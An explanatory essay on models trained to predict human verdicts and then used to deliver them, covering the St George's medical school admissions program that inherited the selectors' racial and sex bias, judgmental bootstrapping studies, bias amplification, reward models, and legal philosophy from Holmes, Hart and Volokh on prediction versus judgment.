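# When models trained to predict human verdicts are made to deliver them

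## What changes when a predictor of verdicts becomes the judge?

A verdict predictor is a model that takes in a case and outputs the decision a human judge would reach, where the judge may be an examiner grading essays, a doctor reading a scan or an official sorting applications. Developers train it on past cases and the verdicts people gave, often because there are no other answers to learn from. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) mentions radiological tools that predict radiologists' diagnoses and hate-speech tools that predict human annotators' labels. While the model only forecasts, its mistakes can be found by comparing its output with the human verdict. Some institutions instead use the forecast as the decision. Usually no human then judges the case, so there is no verdict to compare, and anyone who trusted the model's accuracy has to reconsider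 what that accuracy meant.

A London medical school took this step more than forty years ago, and a public inquiry later looked into what followed.

### The St George's admissions program

In the 1970s St George's Hospital Medical School had 2,000 to 2,500 applicants a year for about 150 places. Academic assessors rejected three-quarters of them on the written application alone. About 70% of those interviewed got an offer, so most of the selection happened before the interview. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, thought a computer could do this first screening. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants and wrote a program to "mimic" them. He wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors.

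Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, report that Franglen kept modifying the program until by 1979 it had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. That year the school had both the computer and human assessors review applications. IEEE Spectrum instead describes the result as agreement 90 to 95 percent of the time. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a program that marked every applicant five points below the panel would correlate with it perfectly and match none of its scores. High agreement can also mislead. If the panel refused three-quarters of applicants, a program that refused everybody would agree with it on 75% of interview decisions. Still, on either measure the program tracked the panel closely, and the administrators took the figure as proof that it could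 replace the human selectors. By 1982 it did all the initial selection.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average. Lowry and Macpherson estimated that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of sex or racial origin. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) describes the 60 as non-Caucasian candidates in a single year, so the figure is best read as a rough upper estimate.

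Some staff had earlier grown worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants, reviewed the program and found rules that gave weight to name and birthplace. Franglen assured them that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. The school later maintained that nobody had raised the racial element with it when it reviewed the program. According to City St George's' *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych*, two senior lecturers, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke and the clinical pharmacologist Joe Collier, published a paper in 1986 with evidence of racial and sexual discrimination in student selection across London's medical schools. In December of that year they reported the St George's program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission published its findings on 25 February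 1988. Four days later, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, a minister told the House of Commons that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures.

One reason the bias lasted so long is that St George's intake looked diverse. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that many applicants whom the ordinary route had served badly got the grades and entered through clearing, the late round that fills vacant places once exam results are out. Clearing accounted for 37% of the school's non-Caucasian students and 11% of its Caucasian students.

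### Cases, labels and the two kinds of verdict

Franglen worked out his rules by hand. Developers now usually leave that step to a learning algorithm, partly because people cannot always explain how they decide. They give the algorithm training data, a collection of past cases that each come with an answer, called a label. The algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels. For a verdict predictor, the label is a human verdict, which at St George's would be the panel's grading of an application.

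Four symbols are enough to follow what happens next:

- *x* is the case as the model receives it, such as the contents of an application form.
- *h* is the verdict a human judge gives on the case.
- *y* is the right verdict, the one the case deserves by the standard the judge is meant to apply.
- *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction of *h*.

Nobody can look up the right verdict, *y*, in a file. At St George's, the law supplied part of the answer. Section 17 of the Race Relations Act 1976 forbade racial discrimination in admissions, so rejecting an applicant because of their surname was wrong whatever the panel thought. But the Act didn't determine which of two well-qualified applicants deserved the last interview. People can often show that particular verdicts are wrong without being able to write down the right verdict for every case.

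The verdict of record is whichever verdict takes effect, regardless of who or what produced it. In 1979 human assessors still graded every application, so Franglen could compare the program's output *f*(*x*) with the human verdict *h* and count the differences. From 1982 the program's score decided who got an interview, and most applicants had no human verdict. Even if the formula stayed the same, *f*(*x*) had changed from a prediction that *h* could prove wrong to the decision itself.

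This change raises three questions: whether *h* was a good target to copy, whether the test against *h* was fair, and how to detect errors now that *h* is no longer available.

**Whether *h* was a good target.** The test before deployment measures how often *f*(*x*) differs from *h*. The applicant cares how often *f*(*x*) differs from *y*. Only a loose inequality connects the two:

|P(*f* ≠ *h*) − P(*h* ≠ *y*)| ≤ P(*f* ≠ *y*) ≤ P(*f* ≠ *h*) + P(*h* ≠ *y*)

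Here P(*f* ≠ *h*) is the share of cases on which model and human differ, and the other terms work the same way. Suppose a model disagrees with its panel in 5% of cases and the panel is wrong in 10%. The model is wrong in only 5% of cases if every disagreement corrects one of the panel's mistakes, but in 15% if every disagreement adds a new mistake. The test measures only the 5% disagreement. Whether copying tends to cancel human errors or preserve them depends on what kind of errors they are.

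The St George's figures show that the test can rank a discriminatory program above a fairer one. If, as Lowry and Macpherson assume, the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system, and the panel would have refused the same 60 applicants, then a perfect copy of the panel would have scored 100% and kept all 60 wrongful refusals. A program that gave those 60 applicants interviews and otherwise matched the panel would have scored 97%.

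Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, explains that a model trained on "tainted examples" looks good by standard methods of evaluation because those methods treat the tainted labels as the truth. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) sets out a framework for labels that stand in for what a decision-maker cares about, and likewise concludes that predicting the stand-in well is not enough to establish valid predictions of the real target.

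Even careful and unprejudiced labellers can supply a poor *h* if they answer a different question. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan et al., 2023) compared labels that record a fact about a case with labels that record a judgment on whether the case breaks a rule. Models trained on the factual labels reached significantly different judgments from models trained on the normative ones, and the choice of label could affect performance more than factors engineers routinely worry about, such as dataset size. A developer who wants to predict verdicts therefore needs labels from people who were giving verdicts.

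**Whether the test was fair.** A high score against *h* is informative only if the test resembles the job. Franglen's test was strong in this respect, because people and program assessed the same year's applications. But he had adjusted the program until it matched the panel, and neither the editorial nor IEEE Spectrum reports whether he scored it on applications he had not used to adjust it. A model can fit the cases its developer tuned it on and do worse on new ones, which is why developers normally set aside a separate test set. A score can also be misleadingly high because the training input contains traces of the verdict that will be missing when the model judges alone (label leakage), or because the model has found a shortcut. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of an essay grader that rewards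 sophisticated vocabulary. It may match human graders well, because better writers tend to use such words, but it cannot check whether an essay is logically coherent or factually correct.

While human verdicts (*h*) keep coming in, a model that drifts away from its human judges can be detected by a rising count of disagreements. After 1982, St George's had no such count for its first sift. Even if the panel had kept grading every form, the count would have missed the unfairness they shared, because the panel and the program would have agreed on the applicants both treated unfairly. New human verdicts reveal the gap between *f*(*x*) and *h*, but they don't reveal a gap between *h* and *y* unless the humans have changed how they judge in the meantime.

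At St George's, staff read the program's rules and found that they deducted points for names. They could do this because a person had written the rules down; a large learned model has no such list. Burke and Collier had further evidence in the statistics on London's schools. According to Lowry and Macpherson's summary, the commission recommended that everyone who takes part in selection find out what the program contains, that no one person have sole charge of any stage, and that the national application form ask about racial origin. The last recommendation looks bureaucratic but was probably the most useful, because the share of minority students in a school means little without their share among the applicants, which nobody could find out in 1988.

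### The same change of role inside AI training

Developers of AI systems make this substitution deliberately and on a very large scale. They ask people, here called overseers, to rate or compare a system's outputs, and they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then use the reward model's scores, instead of the overseers' ratings, to train the AI system, which in this role is called the policy. In the notation above, *x* is a request together with the system's response, *h* is the overseer's rating, *y* is the rating the response deserves, and *f*(*x*) is the score used to train the policy. An AI judge is similar, but it is a general-purpose language model that a developer simply asks to do the grading. *NormGym* (2026), a study of how well AI agents pick up social norms, shows why people use AI judges. It needed 70,000 statements of belief scored from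 1 to 7, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored them all. Thirty human participants then checked a sample and generally agreed with the scores. However, they could see the judge's ratings and reasons, so their answers measure willingness to endorse a verdict, which may differ from the verdict they would have given on their own.

### Predicting a verdict and predicting an outcome

Much of the software that people describe as making decisions predicts outcomes rather than verdicts. A lender can train a model on which past borrowers repaid, and a college can train one on the grades its past students earned. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats this as a separate form of automation from copying human judgment. The lender's model is trained on repayment, which the loan officer does not decide, whereas a model that copied the officer's judgment would be trained on the officer's verdicts, such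 as loan approvals.

The choice of label can even reverse a bias. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove this in a theoretical model of police searches. Officers search anyone whose probability of carrying contraband seems high enough, judging partly by behaviour that never enters the records, and biased officers apply a lower threshold to African Americans. In an invented example, four African American pedestrians look identical on paper, but their behaviour puts their true probabilities at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. Unbiased officers with a threshold of 50% search two of the four, while biased officers with a threshold of 30% search three. A model trained to predict the officers' decision therefore estimates the chance of a search at 50% in the unbiased world and 75% in the biased one, so it inherits the bias. A model trained to predict contraband, using only the people whom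 officers searched, estimates the chance of finding it at 60% in the unbiased world and 50% in the biased one. More bias in the data makes this second model more lenient towards the group, an effect Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal.

Neither prediction of contraband is right, since the true average for all four is 40%. The reversal also occurs only if officers act on information missing from the data, their bias takes the form of a lower threshold, and the record of what they found is accurate. The result no longer holds if officers plant evidence or if the analyst assumes that everyone they did not search was innocent. Still, the theorem shows that biased people don't always produce models biased in the same direction. A model that predicts their verdicts does inherit their bias, but whether a model that predicts outcomes does so depends on these conditions.

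*Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020) compares models for child-welfare screening. One was trained on screeners' past decisions and the others on whether families were later offered services. The model of the screeners was significantly worse at predicting that later outcome, with a mean squared error of 0.32, although it had access to information the others lacked. The paper describes this result as unsurprising. A model does best at what it was trained for, and scoring it against outcomes is no more neutral than scoring it against verdicts unless the outcome is what the decision is for.

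*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* warns that an algorithm trained to predict the cost of care may put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. Some apparent outcomes are themselves verdicts. An arrest happens because an officer chose to make it, so a model that predicts arrests is partly predicting officers' decisions.

The distinction between predicting outcomes and predicting verdicts matters most after deployment. A lender that hands decisions to an outcome predictor still learns whether approved borrowers repay, even if it no longer employs loan officers. It doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, a problem statisticians call selective labels. But an institution that replaces a judge with a verdict predictor gets no new labels at all, because the labels were the judge's verdicts.

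## Can a model of a judge decide better than the judge?

From the 1960s on, psychologists found that if they fitted a simple equation to a person's past verdicts, the equation's verdicts were often better than the person's own. Using the equation in the person's place is called judgmental bootstrapping (no relation to the statistical technique of the same name). These results are the strongest case for letting a verdict predictor judge, if what matters is a verdict's accuracy and not the reasons or authority behind it.

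*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) opens by remarking that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and distraction lead the same person to give different verdicts on the same evidence, and that variation can only lower accuracy. An equation always gives the same answer to the same case. If it captured the clinician's usual way of weighing the evidence without the variation, it might be more accurate than the clinician, and researchers could build it without knowing the right answer to any case.

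### Clinicians and an admissions committee

To test this, Goldberg needed cases with known answers. He used the records of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics, whose doctors had diagnosed each of them as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Every patient had 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated each set of scores on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression, which finds the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduce that person's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses in the fitting, and afterwards he checked whether the psychologist or the model came closer to them.

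The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated .31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they were trained to predict. When Goldberg fitted the models on a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the other nine-tenths, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

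Robyn Dawes tried the same thing on graduate admissions in 1971, and *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes the design. In the spring of 1969, the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 students whom the department had admitted between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The admissions committee's original ratings correlated .19 with these later ones. A model of the committee, which used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college, correlated .25. People often cite this result, but the committee's .19 is based on only 23 students, because its rating scale changed slightly from year to year. With so few students, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, so these figures alone cannot show that the model was better than the committee.

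In both studies a model trained on outcomes did better still. A formula that added three of the MMPI scores and subtracted two others reached .44, and a regression fitted to the Oregon faculty's later ratings reached .38. Goldberg therefore proposed copying the judge only where nobody has recorded the outcomes.

### Noise, bias and the average verdict

The copy's advantage is easiest to see if we split a human verdict into three parts:

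*h* = *y* + bias + noise

As before, *y* is the right verdict. Bias is the error a judge makes every time in a given kind of case. Noise is the error that changes from one occasion to the next, averages zero and is unrelated to anything in the case. A model trained to minimise squared error learns the average verdict for each kind of case, in which the noise cancels out.

Suppose an examiner marks essays one point too generously on average, with noise that has a standard deviation of 2 points. The examiner's mean squared error is the bias squared plus the variance of the noise, 1 + 4 = 5. A model that perfectly predicts the examiner's average mark for each essay has the same bias but none of the noise, so its mean squared error is 1. This is four-fifths lower than the examiner's, even though the model was never trained on correct marks.

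A test against human verdicts can make a good copy look worse than it is. In the same example, the model has a mean squared error of 4 against the examiner's actual marks, but only 1 against the right marks. An examiner who marked the same essays again would predict the first marks even less accurately, with a mean squared difference of 8 between the two sets, because both contain noise.

All of this depends on the noise being unrelated to the case. Dawes wrote in the 1971 paper that a model can recover valid principles from a judge who follows them poorly, as long as the judge's lapses are not systematically related to the variables under consideration (quoted in Alpha Architect's *A case study of graduate admissions*, 2013). Harshness towards foreign surnames, like that at St George's, would enter the model as another principle. Goldberg cites a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that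 misconceptions the judges share will also enter the model. The bootstrapping studies give little evidence of how often this happens. They score accuracy by correlation, so the examiner's generosity would not lower the score.

Goldberg also worked out what a copy loses. The accuracy of the model minus the accuracy of the judge is

*G R*ₑ(1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis, and *R*ₛ measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge's verdicts. *G* is the correlation between the outputs of those two formulas. *C* measures the valid knowledge in the part of the judge's verdicts that the judge's formula misses. The first term is the gain from consistency, and the second is the loss from leaving that knowledge out. For the typical psychologist, *G* was .68, *R*ₑ .46, *R*ₛ .77 and *C* .08, which gives a gain of about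 .07 and a loss of about .05. So the psychologists did find valid information in the profiles that a weighted sum could not express, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy by more than that information increased it.

It is tempting to say that the model distils the judge's expertise. Dawes came to doubt this after an experiment with Bernard Corrigan. They built linear models with random weights, keeping only the sign of each one, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour. They made 10,000 such models for each of five tasks and compared them with the judges, with models of the judges and with a formula that weighted every input equally. The figures that Dawes gives are average correlations with the true answer:

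| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Student grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Student grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Value of ellipses, set by a formula | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

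Random weights beat the judges' own weights in three tasks out of five, and equal weights beat them in all five. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding up sensible inputs consistently. People had chosen those inputs and knew whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and Dawes thinks their expertise lies there. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did.

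The claim that a model can decide better than the judge it was trained on is harder to support for larger models. Goldberg's equations helped partly because a weighted sum of a dozen numbers is too crude to reproduce most of a judge's quirks. A neural network trained on enough verdicts can also learn the quirks that recur, so it may predict the judge better than the equations would but improve on the judge less.

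### How copying can enlarge a bias

In the marking example, the copy kept the examiner's bias at its original size, but with yes-or-no verdicts the bias can grow. Suppose judges reject 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, and nothing else in the input helps to predict their decisions. A model that outputs the likelier verdict will reject everyone in group A and nobody in group B, widening the gap in rejection rates from 20 percentage points to 100.

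By rejecting everyone in group A and accepting everyone in group B, the model agrees with the judges on 60% of cases in each group. A model that reproduced the judges' actual rates, by rejecting a random 60% of group A and a random 40% of group B, would agree with them only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who chooses between the two by agreement with the judges, the usual measure of success, will therefore choose the model that rejects everyone in group A.

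Reporting a probability instead of a verdict helps only if the person using it doesn't turn it back into a verdict. If the two groups are the same size and there are places for half the applicants, ranking everybody by predicted chance of acceptance gives every place to group B. The human judges let 40% of group A through because of the same noise that made them less accurate. Real inputs contain other useful information, so the effect of ranking is normally less extreme, but it works in the same direction whenever group membership decides a close case.

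### One judge's verdicts or a pool's

A developer also has to decide which judges to copy. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) used 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where a child should live after the parents separate. French law lists factors that judges may consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's capacities, but doesn't specify how to weigh them. Zambrano used a language model, Llama 3.3, to extract the facts and outcome from each ruling, then trained standard machine-learning algorithms to predict whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both in turn. He trained 13 models, each on the rulings of one presiding judge (between 308 and 824 per judge), and a pooled model on the 11,975 rulings by all the other judges. France bans the reuse of judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, with penalties of up to five years in prison, so he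 replaced the names with dictionary words.

The best single-judge model had a macro F1 score of 92.85, and the best pooled model 82.63. Macro F1 runs up to 100, combines missed cases with false alarms for each outcome, and counts the three outcomes equally. Zambrano concludes that judges have stable personal patterns that do not carry over to their colleagues. The full results support this less firmly than these two scores suggest. Each single-judge model was tested on its own judge's cases, so some may have had an easier test. The 92.85 came from 63 rulings, only seven of them for shared custody, and a model of the same judge using a different algorithm scored 81.94. In the run that produced the 92.85, three of the 13 single-judge models did worse than the pooled one.

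Even if the difference is real, it measures agreement with a judge, not the quality of the rulings. A model can agree better with its judge and still make worse rulings. This happens in the marking example if each examiner also has a personal leaning, which averages zero across examiners and has a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of one examiner then predicts that examiner's marks with a mean squared error of 4, compared with 5 for a perfect model of the whole pool. But measured against the right marks, the single-examiner model has an error of 2 on average, and the pooled model has an error of 1.

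Custody is harder than marking because the law leaves judges some freedom in how they weigh the facts, so some of their disagreements may not be errors. If a court system adopted a model of one judge, a leaning that had affected a few hundred children would affect roughly 100,000 cases a year. A model trained on many judges' rulings spreads the influence more widely, but its own rulings follow a compromise that perhaps no judge would defend.

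Another option is to average the judges' own ratings without using a model. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each profile, the average correlated .35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model's .31. A model of this average scored slightly lower, at .33. According to his equation, this was because averaging had already removed most of the noise, so modeling added little and still lost the knowledge that the model couldn't capture. But averaging takes a lot of work, because every psychologist has to read every case. Modeling only the best psychologist would take less, but Goldberg found no dependable way to identify that person without the diagnoses. The most consistent psychologists were no more accurate than the others.

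### What the judge knows and the input omits

So far the model and the judge have had roughly the same evidence, but often the judge has more. A doctor can see the patient as well as the scan, and an interviewer hears answers that nobody writes down.

Suppose the right mark depends partly on something the examiner can see and the model can't, such as an oral defence of the essay, and that the examiner takes it fully into account. The examiner's mean squared error is still 5, but the model's is now the squared bias of 1 plus the variance of the missing information. If the oral defence shifts the right mark with a standard deviation of 1 point, the model's error is 2, still well below the examiner's. If the standard deviation is 3, the model's error is 10, twice the examiner's. Both have the same bias, so the model is more accurate when the examiner's noise has a larger variance than the information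 missing from the model's input.

When a model fails to predict a judge's verdict, the judge may have had a headache or may have known a fact that the form had no box for, and the two look alike to an outsider. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose a way to tell them apart. They sort cases into groups within which no model of a chosen type can predict the outcome more than slightly better than chance. They then check whether the experts' judgments still correlate with the outcome inside each group. If they do, the experts know something that those models cannot get from the input. The paper also proves that, within such a group, a simple formula based on the expert's judgment has a mean squared error lower than that of any of the models by at least four times the squared covariance between judgment and outcome, apart from a small allowance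 for imperfect grouping. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, where guessing 50% every time has an error of 0.25, a covariance of 0.1 gives an improvement of at least 0.04, less that allowance.

On a set of chest X-rays, human radiologists did not beat the algorithms on average, but their judgment improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and these patients could be identified in advance. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on either the judge or the model.

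The test needs outcomes, and some institutions have only verdicts. Such an institution could still learn something by having two judges see each applicant separately. If both depart from the model's prediction in the same direction more often than chance would explain, noise can't be the reason. They may both have noticed a relevant fact, or they may share a prejudice about something the model never saw. More verdicts of the same kind won't show which explanation is right.

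### Where the copy tends to win

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a review of the bootstrapping literature, covers 259 experimental and real-world settings from 78 papers. On average, the judges' verdicts had a correlation of .55 with the right answer, and the verdicts of their models had a correlation of .64. The models' advantage was largest when the experimenter gave the judges their information ready-made, when the judges had little expertise, and when they had no chance to learn. It was smaller when judges had to find or assess the information themselves. In those settings, the part of the verdict that the model missed also contained more valid knowledge, with an average *C* of .13 against .03. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy on the same cases used to fit them, and they caution that a real test requires new cases.

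Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which judges received feedback, on the grounds that people in real jobs rarely get any. Across 35 studies and 52 tasks, replacing the judge with the model raised the correlation by .07 on average, and the model did better in 42 of the tasks. The gain was .12 over novices but only .03 over experts, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .10, so the average gain over experts may be zero. But when clinicians estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests, models of the clinicians did worse than the clinicians themselves, by .14 and .17.

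An institution thinking of replacing experienced examiners or doctors with a model should therefore expect a much smaller gain than the overall average suggests. Replacement is easier to justify when staff are hurried or inexperienced and all work from the same short form, particularly if there are too few of them for a panel to judge each case.

Whether a model beats the judge can also depend on small technical choices. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, which Dawes describes, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their models about 72%, and Libby concluded that bootstrapping had failed. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. He rescaled them, rebuilt the models from the same verdicts, and found that 72% of the models now beat the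 officer they copied. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, got 80% of the firms right, which beat both the average officer and the average model. Libby and Goldberg could make these comparisons because they knew which firms had gone bankrupt. A bank with only its officers' verdicts could have built either set of models, but it would not have known whether they were more accurate than the officers.

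## Is predicting a verdict the same act as giving one?

The bootstrapping studies scored both judge and model by how closely they matched a known diagnosis or bankruptcy. That is fair for a diagnosis, because a psychologist's opinion doesn't change whether a patient is psychotic. But a court's verdict settles what a person owes or whether they go to prison, even when it is mistaken. Legal philosophers were arguing about whether law is anything more than a good forecast of such verdicts long before anyone trained a model to predict them. Much of what they said also applies to examiners and admissions panels.

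### The lawyer's forecast

The best-known statement that law consists of predictions comes from Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts. In *The Path of the Law*, Holmes (1897) says that people pay lawyers to predict when courts will take their money or lock them up. He defines the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". To separate law from morality, he imagines a "bad man" who has no ethical scruples but wants to stay out of jail. For this man, a duty to keep a contract is just a prediction that he will have to pay damages if he breaks it.

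Holmes also says that a lawyer leaves out that the client wore a white hat when making the contract because the lawyer expects the court to act the same way whatever the client wore. A developer can choose a verdict predictor's inputs by the same test, keeping a fact if it helps predict the decision. At St George's, an applicant's surname would have passed that test if the panel was as biased as the program.

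This attitude suits an adviser. A lawyer who believes that the local judge dislikes tenants should warn a tenant, even if the judge is wrong. But Holmes did not tell judges to decide cases by forecasting. In the same lecture he complained that they had failed to recognise their duty to weigh "considerations of social advantage". A forecaster can predict that judges will neglect this duty, but needs some other standard to criticise them for it.

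### Hart's scorer

H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford philosopher of law, made the classic reply in "Persistent Questions", the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that a judge who punishes someone takes the rule as a guide and the breach as the reason for punishing. A spectator can use the same rule to predict the punishment, but that use is irrelevant to the judge.

Suppose a judge who can't decide whether to convict tries to decide by predicting her own verdict. Her prediction will be accurate whichever verdict she predicts, as long as she then delivers it. So aiming for accuracy gives her no reason to prefer either verdict, and she has to go back to the evidence and the rule.

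A later chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, allows that the prediction theory may fit what private people and their advisers say about the law, but holds that it cannot fit a court's own statement of a rule. Hart adds that such predictions usually work because the people being predicted accept a rule and are not making predictions themselves. We can predict that a chess player will move the bishop diagonally because chess players accept the rule that bishops move that way. Similarly, many of the regularities that a verdict predictor learns exist because judges were trying to follow rules.

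Hart argues that a supreme court's ruling can be final and still be wrong. A sceptic might object that calling it wrong changes nothing, since the ruling stands anyway. Hart responds with the example of a game. At first the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and they mostly agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. From then on "the score is what the scorer says it is", in the sense that no player's count can alter the result. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If a drunken scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though recording it was a mistake.

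Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", where the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses to say. A player who calls out the score in that game can only be guessing the scorer's next ruling, and the scorer can't be right or wrong. Players are still playing cricket if the scorer occasionally makes a bad ruling, but not if bad rulings become frequent and they go on accepting them.

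### What counts as an error once the model is in office

Suppose that the batsman never moved, that the old scorer would have given him a run anyway, and that a model trained on the old scorecards gives him one too. The model is wrong by the scoring rule, which fixes the right verdict *y*, but right by the old scorer's verdict *h*. It is also right by the verdict of record, but only because its own output is now that verdict, so any number of runs it gave would have counted as right.

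If an institution defines a correct verdict as whatever the judge says and then makes the model the judge, it can no longer say that the model has misjudged a case. Probably nobody would choose this definition on purpose, but it is easy to adopt without noticing. Developers report agreement with human verdicts as accuracy, staff get used to treating the human verdict as the correct answer, and then the model replaces the human. The institution could instead define a correct verdict as the one the human would have given, but then any mistake the human would have made would count as correct.

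Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new country in 2030 where a language model called Judge.AI decides every case and will tell any citizen beforehand how it would rule on a planned action. Holmes's bad man, who only wants to know what the courts will do, would have all the information he needs. But a machine that always ruled against the party whose name came first in the alphabet would be just as predictable. Kieffaber also stipulates that Judge.AI interprets legal texts far better than the median federal judge, which makes sense only if some ways of interpreting a text are better than others, whatever the official interpreter says.

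The scoring example is easy because the rule is clear. Hart thought every rule is unclear in some cases. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars and buses, but the people who wrote it may never have thought about an electric toy car. Somebody then has to choose between quiet in the park and the children's fun. Hart conceded that in such cases a guarded prediction of the court's choice is often the best answer a lawyer can give.

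Even when a new question has no settled answer, a verdict predictor can be wrong, because it is predicting the choice a person would make after thinking about the question. A model trained on cars and buses will output some verdict on the toy car, depending on which past cases it most resembles in the features the model has learned. If that verdict takes effect, it sets a park policy on toys that nobody has considered. Hart criticised lawyers who freeze a rule's meaning and so settle future issues "in advance, but also in the dark", and using a frozen model can do the same.

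### Judging as input and output

In *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) object to research that studies courts as systems that turn briefs into decisions. They compare this approach to that of a forecaster who might predict a storm cloud's path over Lake Ontario from records of 10,000 past clouds, without understanding the atmosphere. They also compare it to the psychology of B. F. Skinner, which related stimuli to responses and left the mind out.

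Pasquale and Cashwell's main target is a 2016 study by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues, whose model predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. It was right 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, but it took its facts from the court's own judgments, which leaked information about the verdict (label leakage). The model relied on the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases and ignored grammar and word order. For cases about private and family life, the most predictive group of words included "son", "body", "result" and "russian". Pasquale and Cashwell warn that if the court used such a model to decide which applications to hear first, it might prioritize cases involving sons over those involving daughters, and Russians over Poles.

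Their legal objection is that irrelevant factors should not affect a decision, whereas a forecaster may use anything that works. They imagine researchers recording the judges' breakfasts and the size of their shirt buttons until something predicts the verdicts equally well. This example mixes chance correlations with real ones. A chance correlation with buttons would usually vanish when the researchers tried the model on new cases, but one like the correlation at St George's between surnames and rejection would persist as long as the selectors discriminated. The objection is most serious for real correlations, because better prediction doesn't remove them.

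Pasquale and Cashwell also point out that judges must explain important decisions and can be questioned and rebuked. Christine Remington, a Wisconsin assistant attorney general, had defended sentencing software by saying that a judge's head is "a black box, too". Pasquale and Cashwell answer that a written opinion is generally much less opaque than a machine-learning algorithm. That reply was strong when the algorithm counted words and returned a yes or no, but it is weaker now that language models can write a legal argument to go with the verdict.

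In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that we should evaluate an AI judge by its output, not its method. He proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average human judges write opinions on the same cases. A panel of experts assesses the opinions without knowing which ones the program wrote. If the panel finds the program's opinions at least as persuasive as the average judge's, the program is good enough to judge. Volokh also imagines two AI judges, one that applies programmed legal rules and another that generates millions of opinions and screens them against precedent. He would appoint the second if the panel thought its opinions fit the rules better.

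Volokh's contest deals with Hart's problem better than a test of agreement with past verdicts. The experts apply the rules themselves, so they can mark a program down for copying a judge's mistake and give it credit for avoiding one. They may also be persuaded by a clever but bad argument. Volokh admits that evaluators have biases and blind spots, but says the same is true of people who choose human judges. But passing the contest once shows only how the program did on those cases, so an institution that wants to know whether its AI judge still applies the rules well has to keep experts who can apply them without its help.

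### Do the stated reasons produce the verdict?

A judge's reasons show the losing side what to challenge and let a higher court check whether the judge relied on something forbidden. They serve neither purpose well if they had nothing to do with the decision. Holmes warned that "you can give any conclusion a logical form." A developer could pass a verdict predictor's output to a language model and ask it for a justification. If the predictor had output the opposite verdict, the language model could have justified that one instead. An appeal court would be reviewing an argument that played no part in the decision.

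In the past, a careful opinion was at least some evidence that somebody had worked through the case. In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re (2024) expects AI to make opinions easier to produce and often less deliberative, which would make them weaker evidence of that work.

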